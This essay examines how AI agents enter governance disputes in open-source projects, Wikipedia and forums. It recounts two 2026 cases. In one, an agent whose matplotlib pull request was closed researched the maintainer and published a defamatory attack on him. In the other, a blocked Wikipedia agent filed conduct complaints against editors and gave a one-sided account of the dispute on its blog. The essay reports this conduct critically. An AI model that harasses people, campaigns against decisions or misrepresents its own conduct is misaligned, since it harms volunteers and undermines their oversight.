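# How AI agents should behave in governance disputes in online communities

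## Governance disputes online and how agents come to be in them

Volunteers write much of the software that other software depends on, edit Wikipedia and moderate Reddit's forums. They also govern these communities themselves. A governance dispute is a conflict over who makes a community's decisions, under what rules, and who may take part. People argue over whether a moderator was right to remove a comment, whether a project should do more to recruit women, or whether a founder should keep final authority over decisions.

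By 2026, some of the accounts in these communities belong to AI agents. An agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions, such as posting comments or opening pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code, submitted for review). Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its instructions. An agent that encounters a governance dispute can take a side, stay neutral or step back. The right choice depends a good deal on how the community makes its decisions and whether an agent has any role in them.

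### How volunteer communities decide

Most open-source projects start with one person in charge and stay that way. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes rule by a single founder as the default that hosting sites build in. The founder is the first maintainer, a person who can accept or reject changes. Some well-known projects have moved to shared rule, though the founder of Linux still leads it. Debian, an operating system, began a transition in 1997 that ended in annual elections. The web framework Django replaced its single leader with a core team in 2014, and Python's developers later drew on Django's example when they set up an elected board.

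A community's official titles do not show how it settles arguments. In *How do open source projects make decisions*, Robertson (2026) compared 16 projects and standards bodies and found three kinds of rule: a vote against a written threshold, consensus that anyone can block until a named body overrides the block, and a final say for one person, company or small group. Most projects mix two of them, often with one rule for code and another for money and leaders. Consensus rarely means that everybody agrees. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts several hundred projects, uses "lazy consensus", under which a proposal passes if nobody objects. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, uses "rough consensus", under which the group must address every objection but need not accommodate it. Someone with the final say may also rarely go against the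 community. While Python was still under its founder, rulings on proposals by the founder or a delegate matched community opinion 99 times out of 100 when the community had formed one.

Wikipedia's editors also work by consensus. Their discussions often include a poll, but the result is supposed to depend on the quality of the arguments rather than a simple majority. Editors who disagree about an article start on its talk page. If that fails, they can post a neutrally worded notice on a noticeboard, ask volunteer moderators to suggest a compromise, or open a request for comment (RfC), an open discussion in which the community settles a contested question or rule. A bot sends these requests to editors who have had no part in the dispute. An editor who objects to the deletion of an article can appeal to a separate review board, and an elected Arbitration Committee makes binding decisions on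 misconduct cases that other processes have not settled.

Software projects tend to handle misconduct through a code of conduct, which states the behaviour the community expects, and a committee that hears reports of breaches. GNU requires a committee of at least three members for GCC, its compiler collection, and the project's steering committee appoints them. The committee should acknowledge a report within 24 hours, and it collects the relevant records before it acts. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and other infrastructure software, describes a typical outcome in its *Code of Conduct Transparency Report*. In 2025, CNCF received a complaint about how a maintainer communicated. Its ombudsperson investigated, the committee found a pattern of violations across multiple reports, and the maintainer received a formal warning and had to take a communication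 course.

Few projects write all this down where a newcomer would look for it. In *Governance in Practice*, Oliveira, Conte and colleagues (2026) searched 1,000 popular GitHub projects under each of eight licences for a file with "governance" in its name. Of the 8,000 projects, 72 (0.9 percent) had one, and only 54 of those files had anything in them. Projects may well keep their rules on a website or under another file name, so the share with written rules is probably higher. Role titles are a poor guide as well, because a "maintainer" can have quite different powers from one project to the next.

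All of these arrangements depend on standing, the recognised right to be heard or counted in a community's decisions. In a vote, standing gives you a ballot. Under lazy consensus, it gives you the power to stop a proposal by objecting, and on Wikipedia it is closer to a right to have your argument weighed. None of these rules was written with agents in mind, though some communities have begun to add rules on AI.

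### Three kinds of dispute

Moderation disputes are about what a community lets people post, and moderators often disagree with each other. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove posts or comments, taken from five years of moderation logs in 24 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums. They counted a case as disputed when at least two moderators had taken opposite actions on the same item, and disputed cases accounted for 13.54 percent of the actions. All 24 communities had opted in to public logging, and most are political or otherwise controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism, so the share across Reddit as a whole could easily be different.

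Much of this is crude automation. Bots took 44.1 percent of all actions, and many disputes began when a keyword filter removed something harmless and a person restored it. One filter for racist terms caught a commenter who had joked about being a "europoor". The paper reports that cases involving a bot make up 46 percent of disputed actions, but also that 87 percent of disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a human. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the size of the bots' role is uncertain. The bots were mostly simple filters rather than AI agents, since the researchers discarded everything logged after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

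Disputes between human moderators depended more on judgment. Among cases where moderators had given a reason, trolling made up almost 10 percent of the disputed ones and 5 percent of the undisputed ones. Brigading, in which users of one subreddit move into another to manipulate its discussions, was also overrepresented in disputes. Moderators have to guess at intent in both kinds of case. When one human moderator reversed another, the one who overruled the decision had on average 51 more days of experience. Some of the disputed comments were complaints about the moderators, so removing them also meant deciding who may criticise the people in charge.

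Alipour and colleagues tested whether language models could settle such cases. They gave six models a balanced sample of 24,000 cases, along with each subreddit's description and rules, and compared the models' answers with the last action in the log. They scored the answers by macro-F1, which averages performance over the two possible decisions. A coin flip would score about 0.5 on a balanced sample. Llama 70B, the best model, scored 0.61 where only humans had acted and none had disagreed, and about 0.51 where humans had disagreed with each other. Stronger models exist now and might do better. But where experienced moderators are split, the last one to act was not necessarily right, so agreement with the log is a flawed measure however strong the model is.

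Disputes over inclusion policy are about whom a community tries to bring in and how much effort it should spend on doing so. (Wikipedia's "inclusionists" and "deletionists" have a parallel dispute about content, over which subjects deserve an article.) The best illustration is a survey reported in *Perceptions of the State of D&I and D&I Initiative in the ASF* (Guizani, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2022), which asked contributors to Apache projects about the foundation's work on diversity and inclusion. It received 624 responses, from about 8.5 percent of the community, and 88 percent of respondents were men. The 130 respondents who also answered an open question about the initiative contradicted each other. Some called the work unnecessary or said it got far too much attention, and one felt "oppressed" by it. Others thought the community was not taking it seriously, dismissed it as "lip service"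 and described the foundation as an "old boys club". One respondent had withdrawn from these discussions because they were usually so loud.

Each camp could find support in the same survey. Respondents from gender minorities had 3.36 times the odds of reporting that some members patronised them, but the researchers found no significant difference between groups on whether they had an equal chance of getting contributions accepted. The sample excluded people who had already left Apache, and opinion may have shifted since 2022. Still, more facts alone would not have ended the disagreement, because it was partly about values and partly about which facts mattered.

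Leadership disputes are about who holds power and who can review its use. Robertson (2026), in *Five of 13 open source projects say who hears a conduct complaint*, recalls having a complaint about a WordPress project leader when that leader was the only person to take it to. Robertson then read the conduct rules of 13 projects. Eight specified in writing who hears a report about the people who enforce the code, but only five did so for reports about the project's lead or highest governing body. A few projects send appeals outside. Kubernetes sends them to CNCF, and Node.js sends them to the foundation that hosts it.

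Robertson chose projects with public conduct pages, which tilts the sample towards those that write things down. Robertson also works for a company that hosts two of the 13 projects, WordPress and Drupal. A project with no written route for complaints about its leaders may still have people who would listen to them. But the lack of a written route probably pushes these complaints into public issue threads, blog posts and forums, where agents read and write.

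### Four ways an agent is drawn in

Agents enter governance disputes most directly when their own work is rejected. An agent opens a pull request or edits an article, a human turns the work down, and the agent contests the decision or the rule behind it, so it is a party to the dispute from the start. In 2026 one agent did this at matplotlib, a Python plotting library, and another did it on Wikipedia. There will probably be more such cases, and many will have little to do with code quality. In 2026 GitHub, the main hosting site for open-source projects, gave projects settings to switch off pull requests or restrict them to collaborators. According to *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026), GitHub cited the rise of AI-assisted pull requests as a reason.

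Sometimes an operator instructs an agent to argue its side of a dispute. A company might want a project to reverse a decision against its product, or a banned member might want help with an appeal. The agent then argues for an interest that other people in the thread cannot see unless somebody discloses it. Any standing the agent has comes from its operator, so an agent acting for a banned member may have none.

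A community can also deploy its own agents as helpers. Fatima, Nawaz and Abrar (2026), in *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 7,416 comments that reviewer bots left on 4,532 pull requests opened by coding agents. The comments were civil and mostly about bug fixes, tests and documentation. Pull requests with more bot activity took longer to resolve and got less relevant feedback on average, although difficult changes may attract more comments. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* describes maintainers who refuse all outside code, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and have their own agents build changes from what the community tells them. When maintainers fall out with each other, both camps may want to use a helper agent because it has a recognised role and usually some power.

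Finally, an agent may come across a dispute while doing something else. Suppose an operator asks it to update a project's documentation, which includes a page listing the project's leaders, and two groups are fighting over who those leaders are. The agent has no stake in the dispute and no instructions about it, but any edit to that page will suit one group better than the other. Few projects keep a governance file, so the agent may not be able to find out who has the authority to settle the question.

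### Taking a side, neutrality and stepping back

The three responses are easiest to tell apart by what the agent does, because its operator's intentions are hard to see and its own, if it has any, are even harder to see. In an invented example, a forum for people who repair old synthesizers is arguing over whether to ban a member called Petra. Her critics say that her scathing replies drive newcomers away, and her friends say that nobody else answers the difficult questions. Someone in the thread asks the forum's agent, which normally helps with repairs, what should happen.

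Taking a side means arguing, voting or acting to help one party win. The agent does this if it replies that Petra should go and quotes her five worst posts. It also does this if it gives no opinion but votes in the poll, hides her replies while the thread is open, or posts the same five quotations as "background".

Neutrality means taking part without favouring a party, for example by informing or mediating. In Petra's case, the agent posts the forum's rule on bans, her complete record of warnings and a summary of both camps' arguments, and recommends nothing. If the rule requires two warnings before a ban and she has had only one, the post helps her friends. It is still neutral, so long as the agent included everything relevant and would have done the same if the record had gone against her.

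Stepping back means not entering the dispute, or leaving it and handing the matter to a human. The agent says that it will not take part, alerts a moderator and goes back to answering questions about repairs. If it adds that the thread has been unfair to Petra, it has taken a side. Under lazy consensus, a participant with standing who does not object helps the proposal pass, but an agent without standing has no assent to give, so its silence changes nothing.

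Communities also had trouble with canvassing and sock puppets long before there were agents. Canvassing is recruiting people to a discussion to sway its outcome. The agent would be canvassing if it wrote privately to the thirty members whom Petra has insulted to tell them that a vote is on, but it could post a neutrally worded notice on the forum's front page without canvassing. Sock puppets are accounts that one person runs but presents as independent. If one of Petra's friends sets up six agents under six names and has each of them argue against the ban, they are sock puppets, even if every argument is sound and no two are worded alike. They would not be sock puppets if all six accounts openly named the same operator, though the moderators might still decline to count them as six participants.

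## Two agents that fought decisions against them in 2026

The agents that contested decisions at matplotlib and on Wikipedia both ran on OpenClaw, free software that gives a language model tools and accounts and lets it work for days without anyone approving its steps. Each operator assigned a broad task and left the details to the agent. Both agents had decisions go against them at least partly because they were agents, and both eventually complained about it on a blog. The matplotlib agent immediately criticized the person who had turned it down, while the Wikipedia agent first turned to the site's conduct rules.

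### A closed pull request at matplotlib

On 10 February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request at matplotlib under the name MJ Rathbun. It added nine lines and removed nine across three files, replacing one method of joining arrays with a faster one. In the agent's benchmark, this cut the operation's time by 36 percent, from 20.63 microseconds to 13.18. The two methods can give different results when the arrays have different dimensions, so the agent changed only places where the dimensions matched. In *When AI Fights Back*, Malik judged the code correct.

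Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, had labelled the issue the agent chose a "good first issue", a tag that projects put on easy jobs so that new contributors can learn how the project works. If an agent does the job, a newcomer loses that practice. Shambaugh saw from the account's website that it belonged to an OpenClaw agent. About forty minutes after the submission, he closed the pull request with a one-line note that the issue was for human contributors. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a post on his blog, The Shamblog, he called the closure routine. Coding agents had brought matplotlib a surge of poor submissions, and the project already required a human who could show that they understood any new code.

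Matplotlib might well have rejected the change on its merits too. Tim Hoffmann, another maintainer, ran benchmarks and found a clear gain only for arrays of more than 3,000 elements. According to Malik, Shambaugh came to agree that the speed-up did not justify a sweeping change to the code.

Within hours of the closure, the agent published a post of about 1,100 words on its own website, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It then commented on the closed pull request, linking to the post and accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. In the post, it called it hypocritical that the project had merged a 25 percent speed-up by Shambaugh but not its own 36 percent one. It also wrote that Shambaugh felt threatened by AI, was insecure and wanted to protect "his little fiefdom". The agent had searched the web for personal information about him, and Shambaugh says that it presented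 made-up details as fact.

*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), another post on the agent's site, put the attack under the heading "Counterattack". It also listed the commands the agent had used to look up Shambaugh's contributions, below the note "Research the target". Its lessons included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

Shambaugh replied in the pull request's thread that such personal attacks would normally earn an immediate ban, but that he would wait to see how the situation developed. He added that whoever deployed an agent was responsible for its conduct. The agent then published an apology titled "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned", admitting it had "crossed a line" and promising to read projects' policies before contributing and to keep its replies about the work rather than the people. But it left the original post online and kept submitting code to other projects.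 By 12 February the thread had 45 comments, some from developers trying, for fun, to slip the agent new instructions. Thomas Caswell, a third maintainer, locked the thread so that only the project's collaborators could comment.

Accounts of the case differ by a day, mostly because of time zones. NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* dates the pull request to 10 February. In *WTF*, written for a German outlet, Mossdorf says Shambaugh closed it on a Wednesday, which was 11 February. Malik puts the agent's comment at 05:23 UTC on 11 February, about five hours after the closure. By those times, Shambaugh closed the pull request shortly after midnight UTC, when it was Wednesday in Germany and still Tuesday evening in the United States.

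The length of the gap is less certain, because the agent said everything from its submission to its "public battle" took two hours. Malik dates the apology to later on 11 February, while Mossdorf puts it a day after the attack. It was out by the 12th, when the programmer Willison (2026) mentioned it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a short commentary with the same title as Shambaugh's post.

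The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that roughly a quarter of the people who commented on the controversy sided with the agent. Some of them probably agreed only that a project should judge code by its quality, which people had argued long before this post. Shambaugh spent hours that same day drafting a public answer. He knew how OpenClaw agents worked and that no obsessive stranger was behind the text, and he doubted that the next target would be as well prepared.

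404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the technology site Ars Technica then had to withdraw a story about the case because it included quotations that Shambaugh had never written. Its reporter had used AI tools that made up the quotations.

### The operator and the persona file

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh reproduced and examined the operator's account in a later post on The Shamblog. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent's job was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and open pull requests. It also had to blog often, so the operator could read about its work instead of getting messages from it. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single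 company could see everything the agent was doing.

The operator supervised the agent little. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. After the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator told it only that it "should act more professional". The Decoder quotes an apology to Shambaugh that begins with "if". The operator never explained why the agent kept running for six more days.

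The operator also published the agent's persona file, SOUL.md. OpenClaw agents read this file at the start of each session to learn what character they should have. Rathbun's file opens with a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God". Under the heading "Don't stand down" is advice to push back against humans or AIs who try to bully it. Most of the rest is ordinary advice for making a chatbot less timid. The agent should have strong opinions, keep its answers short, be funny, swear when it suits the moment, look things up before asking for help, and champion free speech. Under "The Only Real Rule", it should not be an asshole or leak private information.

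None of these lines is an instruction to attack anyone. The file also has none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training, and Shambaugh thought the most remarkable thing about the file was how ordinary it was. The attack plainly broke the rule against being an asshole, so a general instruction to be decent was not enough to prevent it.

The file did not explain how projects make decisions. Its instruction "Don't stand down" applies when the agent is right, and the agent was right about its benchmark. But Shambaugh had decided who should get the task, which was his to decide as a maintainer, and had not disputed the benchmark. An agent with this file could easily mistake such a decision for an error it had to correct, though nobody can show that this led to the post.

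Shambaugh considered three explanations and thought it 75 percent likely that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator ordering, reviewing or approving it. GitHub's records, which he analysed in an earlier post on The Shamblog, showed the account active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours in. The agent did everything through GitHub's command-line tool, and it researched and wrote posts of around a thousand words faster than a person could have. The posts had the usual marks of machine writing, while the operator's statement rambled and had spelling errors. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll. Because the attack stayed up after the apology, Shambaugh suspected that no human was monitoring the website.

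This explanation has two versions. In one, the operator wrote a combative file and then paid little attention to the results. Phrases such as "Your a scientific programming God!" and the misspelt "1st ammendment" look like a person's work. In the other, the agent made the file more combative itself. OpenClaw's standard file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator claimed not to know when the lines about standing down and free speech had gone in. The agent had also spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could have picked up ideas there. Shambaugh thought some lines came from the operator and some from the agent.

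Shambaugh put the probability that the operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it, at 20 percent. The operator is anonymous, and nobody can verify their account or the persona file. The only public logs are of the activity on GitHub. The operator could have messaged the agent at any time in those 59 hours, and waited six days before saying anything. OpenClaw was attracting a lot of attention at the time, which gave people a reason to pass off their own work as an agent's. Someone launched a cryptocurrency named after Rathbun an hour or two after the story began to spread widely, although Shambaugh attributed this to opportunists.

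Shambaugh gave the last 5 percent to the possibility that a human posed as an agent and either wrote the post or manually prompted a chatbot to write it. An attack like this had not happened before, and he cites a Tsinghua University study that estimated that humans pretending to be bots produced 54 percent of the activity on Moltbook.

Much of the evidence for the 75 percent chance that the agent acted alone only counts against the 5 percent chance that a person did the work. The round-the-clock activity, the speed and the prose style all suggest a machine, but they would look the same if the operator had typed one line telling it to hit back. The main evidence on whether the agent acted alone or followed an order is the operator's word, the lack of an obvious motive and the agent's testimony. The agent wrote that its operator's guidance came only after the incident, but in the same comment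 it seemed to say that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised against relying on it heavily.

Other observers were less sure than Shambaugh that the agent had acted on its own. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well act this way unprompted, but pointed out that an operator could easily get one to do so. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* considered some human intervention likely, and 404 Media wrote that it was impossible to tell from the information online. Shambaugh had looked closely and his odds are a reasonable guess, but the evidence is also consistent with a 40 percent chance that the operator directed the agent.

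Shambaugh argued that whether the operator ordered the attack matters little to the people targeted, who face easy, untraceable harassment either way. It matters more for working out what would have prevented the attack. The agent would have had to refuse an instruction if its operator ordered the attack, or stop and check with a human if nobody did. Its operator had regularly told it not to check.

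### A blocked account on Wikipedia

The agent on Wikipedia was called TomWikiAssist, or Tom. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest account of the case, Tom began making edits on AI safety and long-term forecasting in the first week of March 2026. It also created several articles, including one about Long Bets, a site for wagers on the distant future. The Wikipedian considered that article competent enough to pass a casual review, but the volunteers who check new articles recognised it as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March.

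Tom answered shortly afterwards that it was an agent built with Anthropic's Claude model and OpenClaw. It also volunteered a notice on its user page that an AI agent ran the account, and it accepted responsibility for checking its facts and sources. Editors could not count on such openness, since agents that edit Wikipedia can easily pass for people. The disclosure did not make the edits permissible, because Wikipedia already prohibited the use of language models to write new articles from scratch (a broader ban followed on 20 March) and Tom had no approval to run as a bot. An editor blocked the account indefinitely.

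A blocked account can usually still write on its own talk page. Within a week, the editor who had blocked Tom asked what Tom had been for, in case it was still running. Tom replied at length a day later and named the person it said was its operator. Wikipedia has a strict rule against revealing users' real identities, so the editors had to work out whether a human was responsible for the disclosure and whether the name was correct.

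The exchange soon turned hostile. Tom posted what amounted to a formal complaint in a new section of its talk page, with "Conduct concerns" in the heading. It cited the civility rule because an editor had called it a "clanker", a slur for robots, and the harassment rule because an editor had tried to halt it. It also cited the rule against personal attacks, arguing that the editors' questions about its operator's identity were an attack on a private person, even though Tom itself had given out a name.

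Conduct complaints on Wikipedia go to a noticeboard for administrators, and the block prevented Tom from posting there, so Tom asked "any uninvolved editor" to consider filing the complaint on its behalf. Tom then lost access to its talk page as well.

After the block, Tom wrote about the dispute elsewhere. In a blog post called "The Interrogation", it accepted the block as fair but portrayed the editors who had questioned it as hostile, and it left out the complaint it had filed against them. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes it protesting that editors had questioned whether it was "real enough" to have chosen its own subjects. It also posted about the dispute on Moltbook, where another agent gave it sympathetic advice. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) quotes a post of 12 March in which Tom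 claimed to have been editing "for weeks" before anyone objected. By The Wikipedian's dates, it had been editing for a few days.

The agent's operator in this case was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial firm. He told 404 Media that he had set the agent to work because important things were missing from Wikipedia and he thought it could do a decent job of adding them. He called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to the editors' efforts to find out who was behind the account. He also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience.

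This admission makes Tom's blog posts weak evidence of what an agent does on its own. They looked more like an aggrieved agent speaking up than anything else in the affair did, but Jacobs may have asked for them. Tom claimed that Jacobs had told it to edit Wikipedia but that it had picked the articles and made the changes without approval, which is consistent with Jacobs's description. Nobody has established who, if anyone, prompted the complaint on the talk page. According to The Wikipedian, an editor found signs in the public record of Tom's code that Jacobs had changed it during the dispute, so he had probably not left Tom entirely alone.

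Some editors wondered whether Tom was an agent. One of them replied that Wikipedia would have to take the same action against a person pretending to be an agent. That seems right for a block, since the edits and the burden on volunteers are the same in both cases.

### Where an appeal becomes a campaign

An appeal is a reasoned request to reconsider a decision, addressed to the people who made it or to someone who can overrule them. A campaign is an attempt to make the decision hurt the people who made it, usually by bringing in an audience that has no say in it. An objection can start as an appeal and turn into a campaign with little change in its content, so it helps to look at whom each agent addressed at each step and what it wanted from them.

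The agent at matplotlib had legitimate grounds to object, because the project had merged a human's 25 percent speed-up but closed the agent's 36 percent one without a technical review. Shambaugh, a maintainer, explained in the thread that the project wanted to bring in new programmers and that speed was only one of its goals. Hoffmann, another maintainer, added that agents can produce code with little effort, while a few core developers still have to review it by hand.

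But the agent never asked about the decision. According to its own record, it went directly from the closure to searching through Shambaugh's contributions. The record mentions an appeal to matplotlib's maintainers only among the next steps, as something to consider "if the gatekeeping continues". So the campaign began before the agent published anything, when it started collecting material on Shambaugh.

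Someone could defend the agent's search of Shambaugh's merged pull requests, since they were public and a complaint about unequal treatment needs a comparison. That defense doesn't cover the agent's claims that he was insecure. The agent had no way of knowing this, and the claims gave matplotlib no reason to accept the code. They could only make a maintainer worry about what an agent would publish after the next rejection. Shambaugh described the episode as an AI trying to "bully its way into your software", and the order of events supports that description, whoever gave the instructions.

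Tom kept its objections within the bounds of an appeal for longer than the other agent did. Its talk page was the one place on Wikipedia where it could still object, and the people who read the page could act on its objections. Its complaint about the word "clanker" concerned a specific remark. It is doubtful whether a rule on civility between editors protects an agent, but raising the point once would have taken very little of the editors' time.

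Tom's request that somebody else file the complaint is harder to judge. Tom made it openly and addressed it to uninvolved editors rather than likely sympathisers, so it was not canvassing in the usual sense, and a human would have had to agree before anything happened. But Tom was asking others to do what the block was meant to stop it from doing. It had also turned a question about its own unapproved edits into three charges against the volunteers dealing with them. An editor could reasonably see this as the start of a campaign.

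By the time Tom moved to its blog and to Moltbook, it had already conceded that the block was fair, and readers there could not lift it. That left only the editors' behaviour to publicise. Tom left out its own complaint, so readers could not judge why the editors had lost patience. Its campaign was still much milder than the one at matplotlib, where the agent named its target in the headline.

Robertson found that many projects have no written process for complaints about their leaders. In those projects a public post may be the only way to appeal, so going public is not always campaigning. Matplotlib did offer other ways to appeal. Shambaugh told the agent that it should first have commented to ask for an explanation, and that the project's documentation listed other channels. He also asked agents not to lobby the project about its AI policy, which the maintainers were still debating among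 themselves. An agent could therefore ask how a rule applied to its pull request, but not press for the rule's repeal.

The agent at matplotlib could have made a proper appeal in a single comment. It could have said that it was an agent, explained how to reach its operator, and admitted that it had overlooked who the issue was for. It could then have asked whether a new contributor could use its benchmark and its list of the three safe places, or whether the project had other work open to agents. This would have given the maintainers every fact in its favour that they could have used. They would probably still have said no, and the agent should then have moved on.

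Wikipedia blocked Tom because it was an unapproved bot, so Jacobs could have applied for approval from his own account, explained what he wanted the agent to add, and accepted any refusal. Tom could have responded to the slur by leaving one short note on its talk page with a link to the remark and letting the editors decide whether it mattered.

Neither agent would have become a good participant just by falling silent. On 19 March, Wikipedia's editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had been editing through connections that made it look like a home user. It ignored their warnings, then stopped without complaint when they caught it. Tom caused far more drama, but it had at least told the editors that it was an AI agent.

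A proper appeal in either case would have needed the agent's operator. The people who run a project can ask a human contributor to explain a mistake and then hold them to the answer. Rathbun could promise to do better, but the maintainers had no way to tell whether it would keep that promise after its operator next changed its settings. The operator was also anonymous and had told Rathbun to handle its own replies. Jacobs could have spoken for Tom on Wikipedia but gave his side to a reporter instead.

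## The case for letting an agent take a side

The agents at matplotlib and on Wikipedia argued mostly for themselves, which is the hardest kind of partisanship to defend. An agent could have better reasons to take a side, such as speaking for a user who has standing, opposing the harassment of a member, or holding evidence that settles a point. It might also have a good argument, which some people think should count no matter who makes it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of neutrality for AI, but even it accepts that there are good arguments for AI designed for advocacy.

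Some ways of helping one side are much easier to defend than others. Suppose the synthesizer forum is still arguing about Petra. An agent is conveying a member's view if Yusuf, who writes English slowly, asks it to post under his name that he wants her to stay. It is reporting if somebody posts Petra's home address and it sends the moderators links to the post and the rule on private information. It is correcting a fact if a critic writes that she has had three warnings and it links to the log, which lists one. It is campaigning if it works for a result, for example by answering every critic, digging up their old mistakes and messaging members who might vote its way.

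A useful test of whether an agent is campaigning is when it would stop. An agent passing on Yusuf's view, a report or a correction is finished once the right people have received it, whatever they decide, while a campaigning agent continues until its side wins or somebody stops it. Reporting and correcting can even be neutral, if the agent would do the same for Petra's critics.

### Speaking for a user

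Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, call for agents that act only in their user's interests, as a lawyer does for a client. They contrast this role with that of a go-between, such as a matchmaker, who moves between the parties. Their main worry was technology companies controlling everyone's agents, but their reasoning also applies to a forum or a software project. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that people delegate when they lack a skill or when someone else can do the job more efficiently. Many members of volunteer communities are in that position. An agent could have spoken for the Apache contributor who found the discussions about diversity too loud to join.

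Some proposals go much further. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) would give every citizen an agent that votes on each law according to its owner's preferences. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving small investors AI proxies that might eventually vote as the investors would if they had more time and knowledge.

That last idea raises the old question of whether representatives should follow their own judgment or their voters' opinions. Political theorists call the first kind a trustee and the second a delegate. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would betray them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had language models play both roles for 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, GPT-4o predicted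 how each person would vote on contested issues, and its answers matched its own default position 63 percent of the time. When it instead judged what would serve the person in the long term, the figure rose to 83 percent. These are older models, but the result shows the risk that if Yusuf's agent acts as a trustee, the forum will get the model's opinion under Yusuf's name.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of agents that argue for people. In it, 746 Americans helped to divide budgets among AI safety priorities in one of three ways: arguing in person with four AI agents, having an agent interview them and argue for them, or giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for arguing in person, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single AI. They found the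 agent about as fair as arguing in person, and generally agreed that it had represented them accurately, though one felt their agent had been "steamrolled".

These ratings come from the people the agents represented. The other participants in each discussion were also AI agents, so the experiment could not show whether human opponents would accept an agent's arguments. That matters more in a governance dispute, where the losing side has to live with the result.

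Satisfaction is also weak evidence of accuracy, because people may not check. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where agents join debates while their users are away, drawing on a stored profile of each user. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote this way began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions were more varied when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic, although there were only 33 of those. Of 91 users, 8 had ever revised an opinion their agent had submitted. The rest may have been content, but many had probably never looked at what their agent submitted.

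A stricter standard is that the group should reach the same result as it would have with the person there. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) defines a good representative this way and tests it with data from small groups in Britain that were drafting shared statements. The researchers replaced people's criticisms of a draft with ones written by models. When the models had been trained on such criticisms, the final statements lost little or none of their appeal to the people replaced, as estimated by another model. When the researchers replaced just one person, a second measure barely distinguished good substitutes from bad ones, probably because the system that wrote the statements tended to ignore outliers. A delegate can therefore look faithful because its criticisms had little effect on the result.

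Agents already vote in some decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online bodies whose members usually vote in proportion to the tokens they own. According to *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026), agents on the UOMI Network cast token holders' votes under preset rules. Agents could raise turnout, which often falls well below 10 percent. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) imagines agents voting for members on a Sunday night or during the summer holidays, but warns that members who trust them too much could lose control. Agents might also give more power to the few people who already dominate. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites an analysis which found that as few as three to five voters could decide most votes in Compound and Uniswap, two financial DAOs.

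*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) simulated an agent's votes on 3,383 past proposals in eight DAOs. The agent matched the final result 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.6 percent for the average human voter. But most of these votes were lopsided. On the 156 proposals where the winning option had 60 percent of the voting power or less, the agent matched the result only 54.2 percent of the time. Agreement with the outcome is also the wrong target for a delegate, because a faithful delegate of someone who is usually in the minority would score badly.

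Even an agent that represented its user perfectly would fit a DAO better than a volunteer community. A DAO decides by counting tokens, so the total is the same whether the owner or an agent casts the vote. But Wikipedia and many software projects weigh arguments and objections, and an agent can write far more of both than its user would. It is also unsettled whether people may use agents to exercise rights they already have, which *Delegation Rights* (2026) calls the "delegation gap".

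None of this defeats the argument for Yusuf. A forum that would let a friend translate for him has little reason to object if an agent does the same. But the agent should ask him about this dispute rather than guess from his profile, show him the text before posting it, and say that it wrote the post. It should also check with him before answering replies. Kapoor and colleagues want agents to carry credentials that link them to an accountable person or company, and admit that ensuring an agent's loyalty is far from solved. Having Yusuf approve each post is an easy substitute for a guarantee of loyalty.

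### When one side is in the wrong

Suppose a few members follow Petra from thread to thread and insult her. If an agent responds by posting a fair summary of both camps, it treats the abuse as one of two reasonable positions. The abuse continues, and whoever has more friends on the forum benefits. Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, argue that ignoring an insult implicitly condones it. They cite research on bullying that found bystanders can make the harm worse by staying passive and can reduce it by stepping in.

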